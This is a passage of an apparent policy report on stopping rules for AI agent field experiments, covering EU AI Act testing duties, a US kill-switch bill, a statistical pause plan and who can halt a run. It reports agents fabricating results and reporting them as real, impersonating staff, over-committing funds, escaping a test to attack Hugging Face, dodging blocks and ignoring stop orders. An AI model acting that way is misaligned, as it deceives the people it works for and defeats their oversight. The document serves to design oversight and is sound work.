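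Promises are easier to value when they involve goods with a market price. The Cybertruck that Andon Labs' agent sold for $1 could have counted towards a loss limit at its full retail price. A promise to a sponsor that a Guardian reporter will attend is much harder to value, because the loss depends on how the sponsor responds.

EU trading firms must check their own logs against records from trading venues, brokers and others, in real time where those parties provide real-time data. An experimenter can similarly check an agent's payments against bank records. But there is usually no independent list of an agent's promises, and an outsider may have understood a vague message as a firm commitment.

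Knight could sell its unwanted shares, although at a large loss. An experimenter can't undo a broken promise that way. Someone has to contact each person affected, and some of them may already have spent money or turned down other offers.

A loss limit also protects outsiders less well in an agent experiment than it would have in Knight's case. Knight could disturb share prices only by building up large positions of its own, so a limit on its capital would also have protected other investors. A limit on an experimenter's losses does not protect people who pay an agent in advance, such as the stallholders in the charity sale.

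FINRA does not seem to consider the existing controls sufficient for AI agents. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises FINRA's view that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

Agents that write to people are usually much slower than trading software. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas AI Village's agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, or about 20 a day. A person could easily have read those emails before they went out, which would have been impossible with Knight's orders. A person can therefore check what an agent's messages claim and promise, while software enforces limits on its payments and number of messages.

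## Laws that require a test to be suspended or ended

No rule for AI agents is as broad as the one requiring every US broker with direct access to the markets to have automatic limits. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It can require a company to suspend or end a real-world test, but only for certain kinds of AI system. A bill in the US Congress would let the government order the shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, but it exempts small and non-commercial operators.

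### Conditions for a real-world test in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people before releasing it if the company meets a list of conditions.

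Suppose a company wants to test an agent that screens job applications for a chain of cafés in Sweden. Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Act's definition of the plan doesn't mention stopping rules. The company sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company must also register the test. It can run for up to six months, or up to a year if the company notifies the authority before extending it.

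Each applicant must give informed consent. Article 61, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company to document the consent and give the applicant a copy. The company must also explain how to have the agent's decision reversed or disregarded, and provide the test's registration number and a contact. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted. Only some law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent.

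Qualified people with the authority to act must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. If the screening agent wrongly rejects someone, a person can reconsider the application while the job is still open. An agent that emails strangers would have trouble meeting this condition unless a person reviewed each draft.

The Act gives the rights to consent and withdraw to "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate in the test. A job applicant clearly participates, but a supplier who gets an unexpected email from an agent may not. If the supplier is a subject, the company needs their consent before the agent first writes to them. If the supplier is not a subject, they have neither right, even though they may lose time or money because of the test.

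### The duty to suspend, and the authority's powers

A company that identifies a serious incident during a test must report it to the authority. Under the paragraph quoted in Cyberday's *Article 60.7*, it must also take "immediate mitigation measures". If it can't, it must either suspend the test until it has taken them or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends.

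A company that can fix the problem at once therefore doesn't have to pause. If it does pause, the paragraph doesn't require the authority's agreement before the test resumes, so the company initially decides whether its fix is good enough. OpenAI's July restart shows the risk, since its agents were soon back on the internet.

The authority can also demand information and inspect a test without warning, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Under Article 76, it can suspend the test, end it, or order changes to any part of it, whereas the ethics committee in Zurich could only advise. The authority can act if "any third party" reports a serious incident, or if it has grounds to think the company isn't meeting the conditions. If the café chain's applicants had never consented, it could suspend the test without evidence of harm.

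The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, complicates enforcement against the largest AI companies. It gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcement in most cases where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, by which time a six-month test could be two-thirds finished. The AI Office can act sooner, including in response to a complaint.

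### Three events tested against the definition

The Act's definition of a serious incident appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
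- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property. The table applies the definition to events from earlier cases, then separately addresses whether Article 60 would cover the agent.

| Event | Serious incident? | Covered by the testing rules? |
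|---|---|---|
| AI Village's agents tell charities that Heifer International endorsed their benefits tool | Almost certainly not. The emails were misleading, but nobody has reported harm to health or property. | Probably not. Emailing charities is not a listed high-risk use. |
| An agent in Manchester places a £1,426 catering order that the project cannot pay for | Very unlikely. The loss could hurt a small caterer, but it is hard to call it serious harm to property. | No. Planning a meetup is not a listed use, and Manchester is outside the EU. |
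| The Stockholm café's agent writes to licensing officials under employees' names | Possibly, if it infringed the employees' rights | Probably not. The café is in the EU, but dealing with a licensing office is not a listed use. |

The impersonation comes closest to meeting the definition because attaching employees' names to statements they never made might violate EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The definition says that harm to property must be serious but doesn't expressly say that a rights infringement must be. Read literally, it might cover an agent that finds a programmer's hidden email address but not one that leaves a caterer unpaid, though an authority might well read it more narrowly. Somebody would also have to establish that the agent's conduct broke the law, which takes much longer than noticing a false signature.

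The café's agent also managed staff, and employment is a listed area. If that made the whole system high-risk, its letters to officials could matter too, because the definition covers any incident involving the system. But Article 60 applies to systems that are not yet in service. Under the Act, a company puts its own system into service when it first uses it for its intended purpose, and an agent running a café for paying customers seems to fit that description. The ordinary rules for high-risk systems would then apply instead of the testing rules.

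Many other experiments would fall outside the Act. It excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could exempt some university projects. It also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation using a system.

### What applies now

Articles 60, 61 and 76 have applied since August 2, 2026. The July amendments did not postpone these articles, but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

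The article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. If an authority tried to suspend a test before December 2027, the company could argue that its system was not yet legally high-risk. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

The delay also gives companies little reason, for now, to seek approval under the testing rules, because they can put an agent into service without the high-risk duties. Under the Act's transitional rule, most such systems will take on those duties later only if their design changes significantly. Experimenters often change an agent's model or tools, so some would lose this exemption quickly.

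The amendments widened the testing rules in other ways. Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses but now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow tests of AI in machinery and some other products under national frameworks.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running an AI system, suspend particular users or shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

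A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order while it waited. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't specify what a company must show before it can switch the system back on.

An order would require a "covered incident", which the company would have to report within 15 days of learning about it. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which have no minimum level of harm, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the last as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's wording is broader and covers a system pursuing any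 goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh might fit that wording if, as the operator claimed, nobody told the agent to attack anyone. But the bill would place no duties on the operator. It covers companies that offer other people a system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also exempts anyone who operates or provides such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

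The bill could still affect small experiments through the companies that supply their models. If an agent caused a covered incident, the Secretary could order the supplier to suspend the experimenter's account. That would stop the agent without shutting down the model for everyone else. A suspension might have worked poorly against MJ Rathbun's operator, who used models from several companies and could have switched to another company's model.

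The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, and exempting this makes sense because companies need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that a planned field experiment qualifies even when it affects strangers. The EU's Act avoids this problem. It generally excludes research and testing before release, but expressly covers real-world testing.

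The exception may even cover the incident that drew attention to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The agents then left the test environment, so the attack itself arguably took place outside the test. Timing may explain the poor fit, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach.

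In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, which should help him promote a new version if this one lapses.

### Whether the law should cover smaller harms

The bill's $100 million threshold is 1,000 times the budget Andon Labs gave the agent running its San Francisco shop. None of the agent field experiments described earlier is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone, but they misled sponsors, wasted suppliers' time and damaged a volunteer's reputation. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill's sponsors describe it as a response to "catastrophic harm", so it was not meant for such cases.

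Leaving small harms to experimenters has practical advantages. Experimenters can stop an agent within minutes, whereas an authority must first learn of the problem and establish what happened. Approval under Article 60 could take 30 days, longer than many agent experiments last. If every false email required a report, AI Village could have had to file hundreds in two weeks, and more serious reports might have gone unread. Compliance also costs money, and the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the burden was heavier than expected. People who lose money can already use contract and consumer law.

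That last remedy is weak when each person loses very little. A supplier who spends an hour sorting out an agent's orders is unlikely to sue, and so is a sponsor misled about a newspaper article. The experimenter may therefore never pay for the harm, even if it affects many people. Leaving the decision to experimenters also depends on their acting on what they know, which AI Village's staff and MJ Rathbun's operator were slow to do.

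Small incidents can also be early signs of larger ones. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns". Knight Capital and OpenAI both had smaller incidents before their serious ones. A duty that begins only after serious harm would not apply to many of these smaller incidents.

The case for some legal duty is stronger, but a duty to report every small harm would be excessive. A lighter law could require experimenters to write a stopping rule before the run, publish a contact address and record how they respond when the rule applies. US trading law takes a similar approach to brokers' credit limits. Knight's accident shows that firms can neglect such a duty, so someone would need to check some of the records.

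Experimenters could then report to an authority only serious harm and misconduct that continues after a correction. For example, they would note the first false email to a charity only in their own records, but would report the café agent's second impersonation of an employee.

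## Setting thresholds for lies, promises and losses: a worked example

A stopping plan for a small experiment can fit on two pages, but somebody has to choose its thresholds. Suppose an experimenter in Leeds gives an agent an email account, a card with £2,000 on it and four weeks to organise an evening of public talks, with tickets at £5. The agent sends about 15 emails each weekday, or about 300 in total, and two reviewers have time to read them all. The thresholds in this plan are illustrative, and a different event, budget or agent would need different ones.

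The plan pauses the run the first time certain serious events occur. It also pauses if lesser false statements become too frequent, or if spending, promises or outsiders' losses pass a limit. Clinical trials combine rules in much the same way. *Design and preliminary report of a randomized phase IIb clinical trial* (Bansal, Stoffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of vaccines meant to prevent bowel cancer in people with an inherited risk. The investigators planned to halt the main phase after a single life-threatening or fatal event (grade 4 or 5). Once at least ten people had enrolled, they would also halt it if 20 percent of participants had a severe event (grade 3).

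They did not count expected reactions to the injections toward the 20 percent. In an earlier phase, all ten people who received the full treatment had developed a grade 3 rash at an injection site, so without this exclusion the rule would probably have halted the trial almost at once. A stopping plan for an agent needs a similar list, written beforehand, of errors too trivial to count, such as misspelt words.

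### Events that pause the run the first time

Partnership on AI recommends more robust monitoring when an agent's actions have high stakes, when they are hard to reverse, and when the agent has wide powers, such as lasting memory and a free choice of tools. These considerations also help in choosing single-event triggers. Reversibility is little help by itself here, because emails can't be unsent and a plan that paused for every irreversible act would pause at the first message. The choice must therefore depend mainly on severity. Partnership on AI counts messages that could create legal liability as high-stakes and scheduling as low-stakes, so a false claim that the hall has passed a fire inspection should be a trigger, but a wrong time for a phone call should not.

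| Illustrative trigger | Why one occurrence is enough |
|---|---|
| The agent writes under a real person's name without permission | It can harm the person named as well as the recipient |
| It makes a false statement about safety or disabled access | Someone could get hurt or be unable to leave the building |
| It asks for money and falsely claims that a third party has agreed to take part | The recipient may pay because of the claim |
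| It gets around a block, for example by opening a second email account | The reviewers can no longer see everything it sends |
| It repeats misconduct after a correction | The mildest response has already failed |

The trigger for intervening when an agent gets around a block depends on what the agent can do. For example, an agent can open a new account if it has a web browser, but not if it can only write drafts.

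The trigger for repeated misconduct needs broad categories. The agent at Andon Labs' café signed a second employee's name after staff told it to stop impersonating the first, and a rule that covered only the first name would have treated this as a new offence. The experimenter should log each correction under a heading such as "false identity". A repeat should trigger the pause whether the agent ignored the correction or lost it from memory.

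A single-event rule makes no allowance for chance, so the list of events that trigger it should be short. If the list includes every embarrassing mistake, the run will pause constantly and the reviewers will look for reasons not to apply the rule.

### A rate rule for lesser false statements

For the rate rule, a message counts as false if it contains a factual claim that the recipient might act on and that the event's records contradict. For example, a message saying that parking is free would count if the hall charges £4. Each false message counts once, however many false claims it contains. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard that covers administrative procedures as well as factory goods, recommends counting this way when one fault in an item may have caused others.

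The reviewers want to tell an agent that makes an occasional mistake from one that regularly misleads people, before it has misled many. Wald (1945) published a method for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test requires two rates of false messages and two risks of error. In this plan, the tolerable rate is 1 percent and the unacceptable rate is 5 percent. The experimenter accepts a 5 percent risk of pausing an agent whose true rate is 1 percent (a false alarm) and a 10 percent risk of clearing one whose true rate is 5 percent (a miss).

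After each message, the reviewers calculate how much more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the tolerable one. A false message is five times as likely at 5 percent as at 1 percent, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. An accurate message is slightly less likely, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With k false messages among n checked:

ratio = 5^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n − k)

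Wald's method pauses the run when this ratio reaches (1 − miss risk)/(false-alarm risk), which is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

1.609k − 0.0412(n − k) ≥ 2.890

and collecting the terms in k gives

**k ≥ 1.75 + 0.025n**

The reviewers can use a short table instead of doing this arithmetic during the run. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, includes an equivalent table that lists how many serious events among how many patients should prompt a review.

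| False messages | Pause if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 messages checked |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 90 |
| 5 | 130 |

Whoever draws up the table should use the more precise constants 1.75102 and 0.024985. With the rounded constants, 2 false messages in 10 would seem to reach the boundary, but the actual ratio is 17.97, below the required 18.

The plan also has a lower boundary of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the first 55 messages are all accurate, the ratio falls to 0.103 and the evidence favours the tolerable rate. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) advises that safety monitors can usually ignore this boundary, because a good record so far is no reason to stop monitoring. In this plan, the count restarts at zero when the ratio reaches the boundary, and the reviewers keep reading.

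For an agent with a 5 percent error rate, the sequential test typically reaches one of its boundaries after roughly 60 messages, or four days. By then the agent will have sent about three false messages. A conventional test with the same two error risks would need a fixed sample of about 130 messages. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test at either of the two rates being tested.

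It is much less decisive about rates in between. An agent that is wrong 2.5 percent of the time has a slightly better than even chance of being cleared. If the experimenter would be unhappy with 2.5 percent, the unacceptable rate is set too high.

### Choosing the rates and the risks

The choice of tolerable rate can matter more than the mathematics. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a version of the test to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and the death rate used for comparison. Yao and colleagues recommend setting the unacceptable rate with experts in the field and simulating how the rule would perform. An experimenter could ask an experienced event organiser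 how often their emails contain a mistake that matters, then try the rule in a rehearsal with volunteers.

The conventional risks of 5 percent for a false alarm and 10 percent for a miss protect the experimenter better than they protect outsiders. A false alarm delays the experimenter by perhaps a day, whereas a miss lets an unreliable agent keep writing to people who never agreed to the experiment. Swapping the two risks would pause the run at 2 false messages within the first 25. Accendo Reliability, a website for engineers, works through a factory example with the same two rates but looser risks of 10 and 20 percent, which extends the limit for two failures to the first 29 items. This plan pauses at 2 false messages only if they fall within the first 9, which is lenient towards the agent by comparison.

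Restarting the count adds false alarms. An agent with a 1 percent error rate typically takes about 80 messages to reach a boundary, so a 300-message run might contain four tests. If each test has the full 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the run has about a 19 percent chance of at least one needless pause. That seems acceptable if a pause lasts only a few hours.

### The objection that every run would end on its first day

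Someone might object that language models make so many false statements that any rule against lies would end every run on its first day. That was nearly true of some agents in 2025. Most of the roughly 300 emails that AI Village's Claude agents tried to send contained errors or falsehoods. If half of an agent's messages are false, the first nine have 512 equally likely patterns of true and false, and only ten of these contain fewer than two false messages. The chance of at least two is therefore 502/512, or about 98 percent, so the run would almost certainly pause on the first morning.

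That would be the right result. On average, such an agent sends its second false message after four emails, so the pause would come after it had misled about two people. An agent with a 1 percent error rate has less than a 0.5 percent chance of triggering a pause on its first day, and one with a 5 percent rate has about an 8 percent chance.

The rule also works for agents that start well. In AI Village's puzzle-game campaign, many of the agents drifted from the facts after five to ten emails. If an agent wrote ten accurate emails and then only false ones, the run would pause at the third false one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have triggered the rule, since AI Digest found that all seven of its emails were truthful. But seven is a very small sample. An agent that is wrong a third of the time would still write seven accurate emails in a row about 6 percent of the time.

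By contrast, a rule that required proof of intent would apply too rarely. AI Digest at first noticed no planned lies. It later searched 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so.

The experiment could also continue after a pause, contrary to the objection. During the pause, the experimenter could correct the agent's notes and give it a fixed list of facts about the event. An agent that misleads two strangers in one morning isn't ready to email strangers unsupervised, so if it kept crossing the boundary after resuming, a person could approve every email before it went out, or volunteers could play the sponsors and speakers.

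### Limits on spending, losses and promises

A cap on the card is the easiest money limit to enforce, but it counts only money that has already left the account. Suppose that after two weeks the agent has paid a £300 deposit on the hall and £100 for posters. It has promised another £500 for the hall, £600 to three speakers and £700 to a caterer, and has sold 80 tickets for £400.

| Measure after two weeks | Amount |
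|---|---|
| Cash spent | £400 |
| Account balance, including ticket money | £2,000 |
| Outstanding commitments (hall, speakers, caterer and tickets) | £2,200 |

The agent has spent only a fifth of its budget, and the balance is the same as on the first day, but it has promised £200 more than the account contains. A limit on cash would not catch this until a payment failed, perhaps on the night of the event.

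Ticket money should go into a separate account that the agent cannot spend from, so that the experimenter can always refund it. That leaves £1,600 on the card to cover £1,800 of bills. The plan could then use these limits:

| What the reviewers count | Illustrative threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | £200 | Software blocks it until a person approves |
| Cash spent in a week | £600 | Pause |
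| Loss to any one outsider | £20 | Pause |
| Unpaid bills and promised fees | 75 percent of the money on the card | Restriction: a person must approve any new promise |
| Unpaid bills and promised fees | 100 percent of the money on the card | Pause |

The reviewers have to check a promise before the agent sends it, as US brokers must check an order before it reaches the exchange. With £1,600 on the card, the restriction starts at £1,200. The hall and the speakers come to £1,100, which is allowed, but the caterer would bring the total to £1,800. Software could hold any email that confirms a booking or mentions a sum of money until somebody has added the cost to the total. Without such a check, an agent can promise far more than it has, as Andon Labs' agent did during its Happy Hour.

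The plan limits the loss per outsider because a combined total can hide one badly treated person. If the agent books two speakers for the same slot, the one who has bought an £80 train ticket loses much more than any one of 16 people whose £5 refunds arrive late, but the total is £80 in both cases. A loss should count when it happens, even if the experimenter repays it later, because repayment is no evidence that the agent won't do it again. The plan could also value people's time at £15 an hour. A supplier who spent two hours sorting out duplicate orders would then have lost £30, enough to pause the run.

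Some promises, such as offering a sponsor an introduction to the mayor, have no obvious price. The agent should make these only with a person's approval, because nobody can sensibly add them to the total. A vague offer to an invited speaker, such as "We'd be happy to help with your travel", should count at the full fare, because the speaker may expect that much.

### Errors that share a cause

The standard behind BSI's sampling plans assumes that faults occur at random and independently, but an agent's mistakes often don't. Suppose the agent writes emails in batches of five, each batch based on a single note in its memory. One note in 100 is wrong, and every email based on it repeats the error. The overall error rate is still 1 percent, which the plan allows, but a single bad batch contains five false emails, enough to pause the run. Over 60 batches, the chance of a pause is about 45 percent,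 compared with at most about 19 percent if the errors were independent.

Five people still received false information, so a pause is defensible, but the reviewers should record both the number of people misled and the number of separate causes. If they trace all five emails to one bad note, correcting the note and the emails may be enough to restart.

### Doubtful messages and unread ones

Reviewers will disagree about what is false. AI Digest described the problems in its agents' emails as "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". Suppose a run must pause at the third false message. The agent has already sent two clearly false messages, and its 40th email claims that tickets are "almost gone" when 30 of 150 remain. The run must pause if the reviewer calls this claim false, but must continue if the reviewer considers it ordinary salesmanship.

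The reviewers can reduce such disagreements by grading the same 30 practice emails before the run and writing down how they settled each difference. For the disagreements that remain, the plan should use the higher count, since a brief pause does less damage than a missed problem. Grading each email without knowing the current count would also help, because a reviewer who knows that one more false message will halt the experiment has a reason to be lenient.

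Reading only a sample makes the rule much slower. If the reviewers had time for three emails a day instead of 15, they would need about 20 working days to check 60. By then the run would be over, and an agent with a 5 percent error rate would have sent about 15 false emails instead of three. Sampling is even worse for the single-event triggers, because someone who reads one email in five has an 80 percent chance of missing a single impersonation. Software should search every message for signs of those events, even when people read only some. The sample also has to be random, since reading the first three emails each morning would miss an agent that drifts by the afternoon.

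The reviewers should base all of these counts on the sent-mail folder, the bank's records and replies from outsiders, not on the agent's own reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that guessed or simulated a result when they could not complete a task, then reported it as real. Several invented a file and presented it as one they had downloaded.

### What a clean record leaves possible

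An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of writing 300 accurate emails in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials with no failures. That limit is 1 percent after 300 accurate emails, but more than 5 percent after the 55 that satisfy the lower boundary. Passing the test therefore does not establish that the agent meets the 1 percent standard.

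*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that researchers can also apply it to subgroups, which is useful when the overall result looks reassuring. If only 60 of the 300 emails went to sponsors, finding no errors in those 60 is still consistent with an error rate of 5 percent in the messages where a mistake could do the most harm.

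The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only half of the false messages and find none in 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

A clean record also does not cover failures that nobody was looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a running upper limit on the chance of encountering a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. The method was designed for tests before release, but live runs have the same problem. The plan should therefore allow a pause for a serious event that is not on the list, provided somebody records the reason.

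### Checking after every message

Reviewers who run an ordinary statistical test every day are more likely to find a false difference, as is a trial committee that takes repeated looks. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons of card-game results that had no real difference between them. Checking an ordinary confidence interval continuously and stopping at the first favourable result produced a false difference in 61 percent of them. The group-sequential boundaries used in clinical trials prevent this when the committee plans a limited number of looks, but an experimenter may want to check after every email or extend the run by a week.

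Anytime-valid methods allow for this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them through betting. In this example, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the agent's error rate is above 1 percent. Each false message multiplies the gambler's money by 5 and each accurate one multiplies it by 0.96, just like the ratio in Wald's test. If the true rate is 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96, which rounds to 1. The gambler has no expected gain, so the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

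The experimenter can therefore keep the same running ratio and drop the lower boundary and the restarts, provided the pause threshold rises from 18 to 20. The run would pause at 2 false messages within the first 7, 3 within the first 47 or 4 within the first 87. The risk of a false alarm would stay at or below 5 percent even if the run lasted eight weeks instead of four. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold for audits in which the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results.

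Software companies already stop faulty releases this way. In a 2026 article, Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes how engineers release an update to a small random group of devices, continuously monitor measures such as loading time, and abort the release if performance gets worse. For this purpose, he prefers anytime-valid methods to a few planned looks because data arrive constantly and every delay exposes more users to a faulty update.

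These methods do not solve the problem of shared causes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that a similar test controls false alarms without requiring independence, but only if the chance of a failure at every step, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below the registered rate. A bad note breaks this condition, because once the first email based on it is false, the next four are certain to be too.

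A long good record can also delay the response to a change in the agent's behavior. If the agent sent 200 accurate emails and then only false ones, the continuous version would pause the run after seven false emails. Wald's version, which restarts the count after every 55 accurate emails, would pause it after three. For a run of several weeks in which an agent's notes keep changing, the restarts seem worth their extra false alarms.

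*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an extreme example of relying on past results. Its software certifies that an agent's success rate is above a chosen level and never withdraws the certificate, which in one test stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. The certificate may correctly describe the evidence from when it was issued, but it is no reason to keep an agent running. A new model, goal or set of tools should also restart the count, because the earlier messages came from a different setup.

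### Registering the plan and recording changes

The experimenter should register the plan before the agent sends its first email, so that others can check whether the thresholds came before the results. Before applying the rules for resolving how AI incidents were coded, Perez similarly fixed them in a dated protocol and time-stamped it in a public registry under embargo. An embargo would suit this experiment because an agent with a web browser might otherwise find the plan and learn which messages the reviewers check. The experimenter could publish the plan when the run ends.

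Researchers do not need a university to register their plans. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an independently funded study with no access to an ethics board. The study still registered its participant exclusion criteria in advance on OSF, a public research registry. Registration does not replace ethics review, since nobody has to approve the plan, but it makes it much easier to spot when a definition has been changed for convenience.

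The registered version should contain the list of single-event triggers, the definition of a false message with the practice examples, the four numbers behind the rate rule, the money limits and how the reviewers will choose messages to read. It should also give the model, the tools and the planned end date. A rule such as "We will stop if the agent behaves badly" would leave every important decision until later. Tyson and colleagues found the same weakness in the stopping guidelines of many clinical trials.

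Some changes will be necessary. Clinical trials amend their protocols when new safety information appears, and an experimenter may discover in the first week that the agent can sell tickets through a channel nobody considered. The experimenter should record the date, the reason and the current counts for each change, and leave the old wording in place. A tighter threshold can apply immediately. Loosening a threshold is more suspect, especially when the count is close to it, so the looser version should apply only to the next run.

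The final report should include what would have happened under the original plan. As a small example, the permission study's researchers extended recruitment for only one of the three groups after random assignment had begun, and reported the results for the original random sample separately. If the Leeds experimenter decided on day six that "almost gone" was acceptable salesmanship, the report should state how many messages that decision removed from the count and on which day the run would otherwise have paused.

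## Who can pause, end and restart a run

A registered plan can specify that the Leeds run pauses at the third false email, but someone still has to pause it. If the only person with the passwords is on a long flight when the reviewers find that email, the agent may write to a dozen more people that day.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from the power to warn, audit or recommend. Under its definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. By that standard, the Zurich ethics committee had no control over the Reddit experiment, and Scott Shambaugh had none over the agent that attacked him.

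### Eight possible holders of authority

The table is a rough comparison, based largely on how people in these positions acted in the cases described earlier.

| Holder | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they stand to gain or lose | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Logs, memory notes and accounts | Minutes, if watching | Wants results and has paid for the run | Everything they set up |
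| On-call engineer | Alerts, servers and logs | Minutes | Little stake in the results, but works with people who have one | The program, its passwords and its network access |
| Independent monitor | Whatever the experimenter shares | Hours to a day | Gains nothing if the run continues | Nothing, unless the experimenter provides a switch |
| Committee | Prepared summaries | Days to weeks | Gains little if the run continues | Usually nothing |
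| Funder or host institution | Reports and complaints | Days to months | Wants results, fears a scandal | Money, staff time and its own network |
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its model | Minutes, once it notices | Earns fees, may get the blame | The model, for that customer |
| Platform | Activity on its own site | Seconds if automated, otherwise days | Wants to protect its users | The agent's accounts there |
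| Affected outsider | The messages they receive | At once, but only if a person reads the complaint | Bears the harm | Only their own systems |

The people with the least reason to keep a run going usually have the least power to stop it. An independent monitor, for example, can only give advice unless the experimenter provides a working off switch before the run.

That switch has to cut the agent off in several places. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds a gap at each. If the provider stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the experimenter cuts off one tool, the program may try another. In the Leeds run, the switch should therefore stop the program, revoke the email password and freeze the card, and a person should then cancel any scheduled messages. Experiments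 in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) show that agents do not reliably halt when told to, so the switch must not rely on the agent to stop itself.

An on-call engineer is often the best person to pause a run because they have the necessary access and no stake in publishing the results. But an engineer who has to judge whether strange behaviour is part of the research may defer to the researchers. OpenAI's on-call staff confirmed a problem on June 27 and still advised continuing. A written threshold helps because the engineer only has to recognise that the agent has crossed it.

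A model provider could suspend an account quickly, but it sees only the text of an email, so it could not tell from a polite invitation that the food bank had never agreed to be a partner. A platform has the same problem, and each can act on only part of the run.

Outsiders may know about a harm before anyone else. Hugging Face could protect itself, but a caterer or a volunteer programmer can usually do little more than complain. Perez observes that AI laws rely mostly on what the regulated company knows, whereas older safety rules gave bystanders a role. On the London Underground in 2013, passengers at Holland Park station pulled the alarm after a fault filled their carriage with smoke. The alarm worked, but nobody told them it had, and about 13 people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. A complaints address likewise needs someone to reply, so that people know their complaint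 was received.

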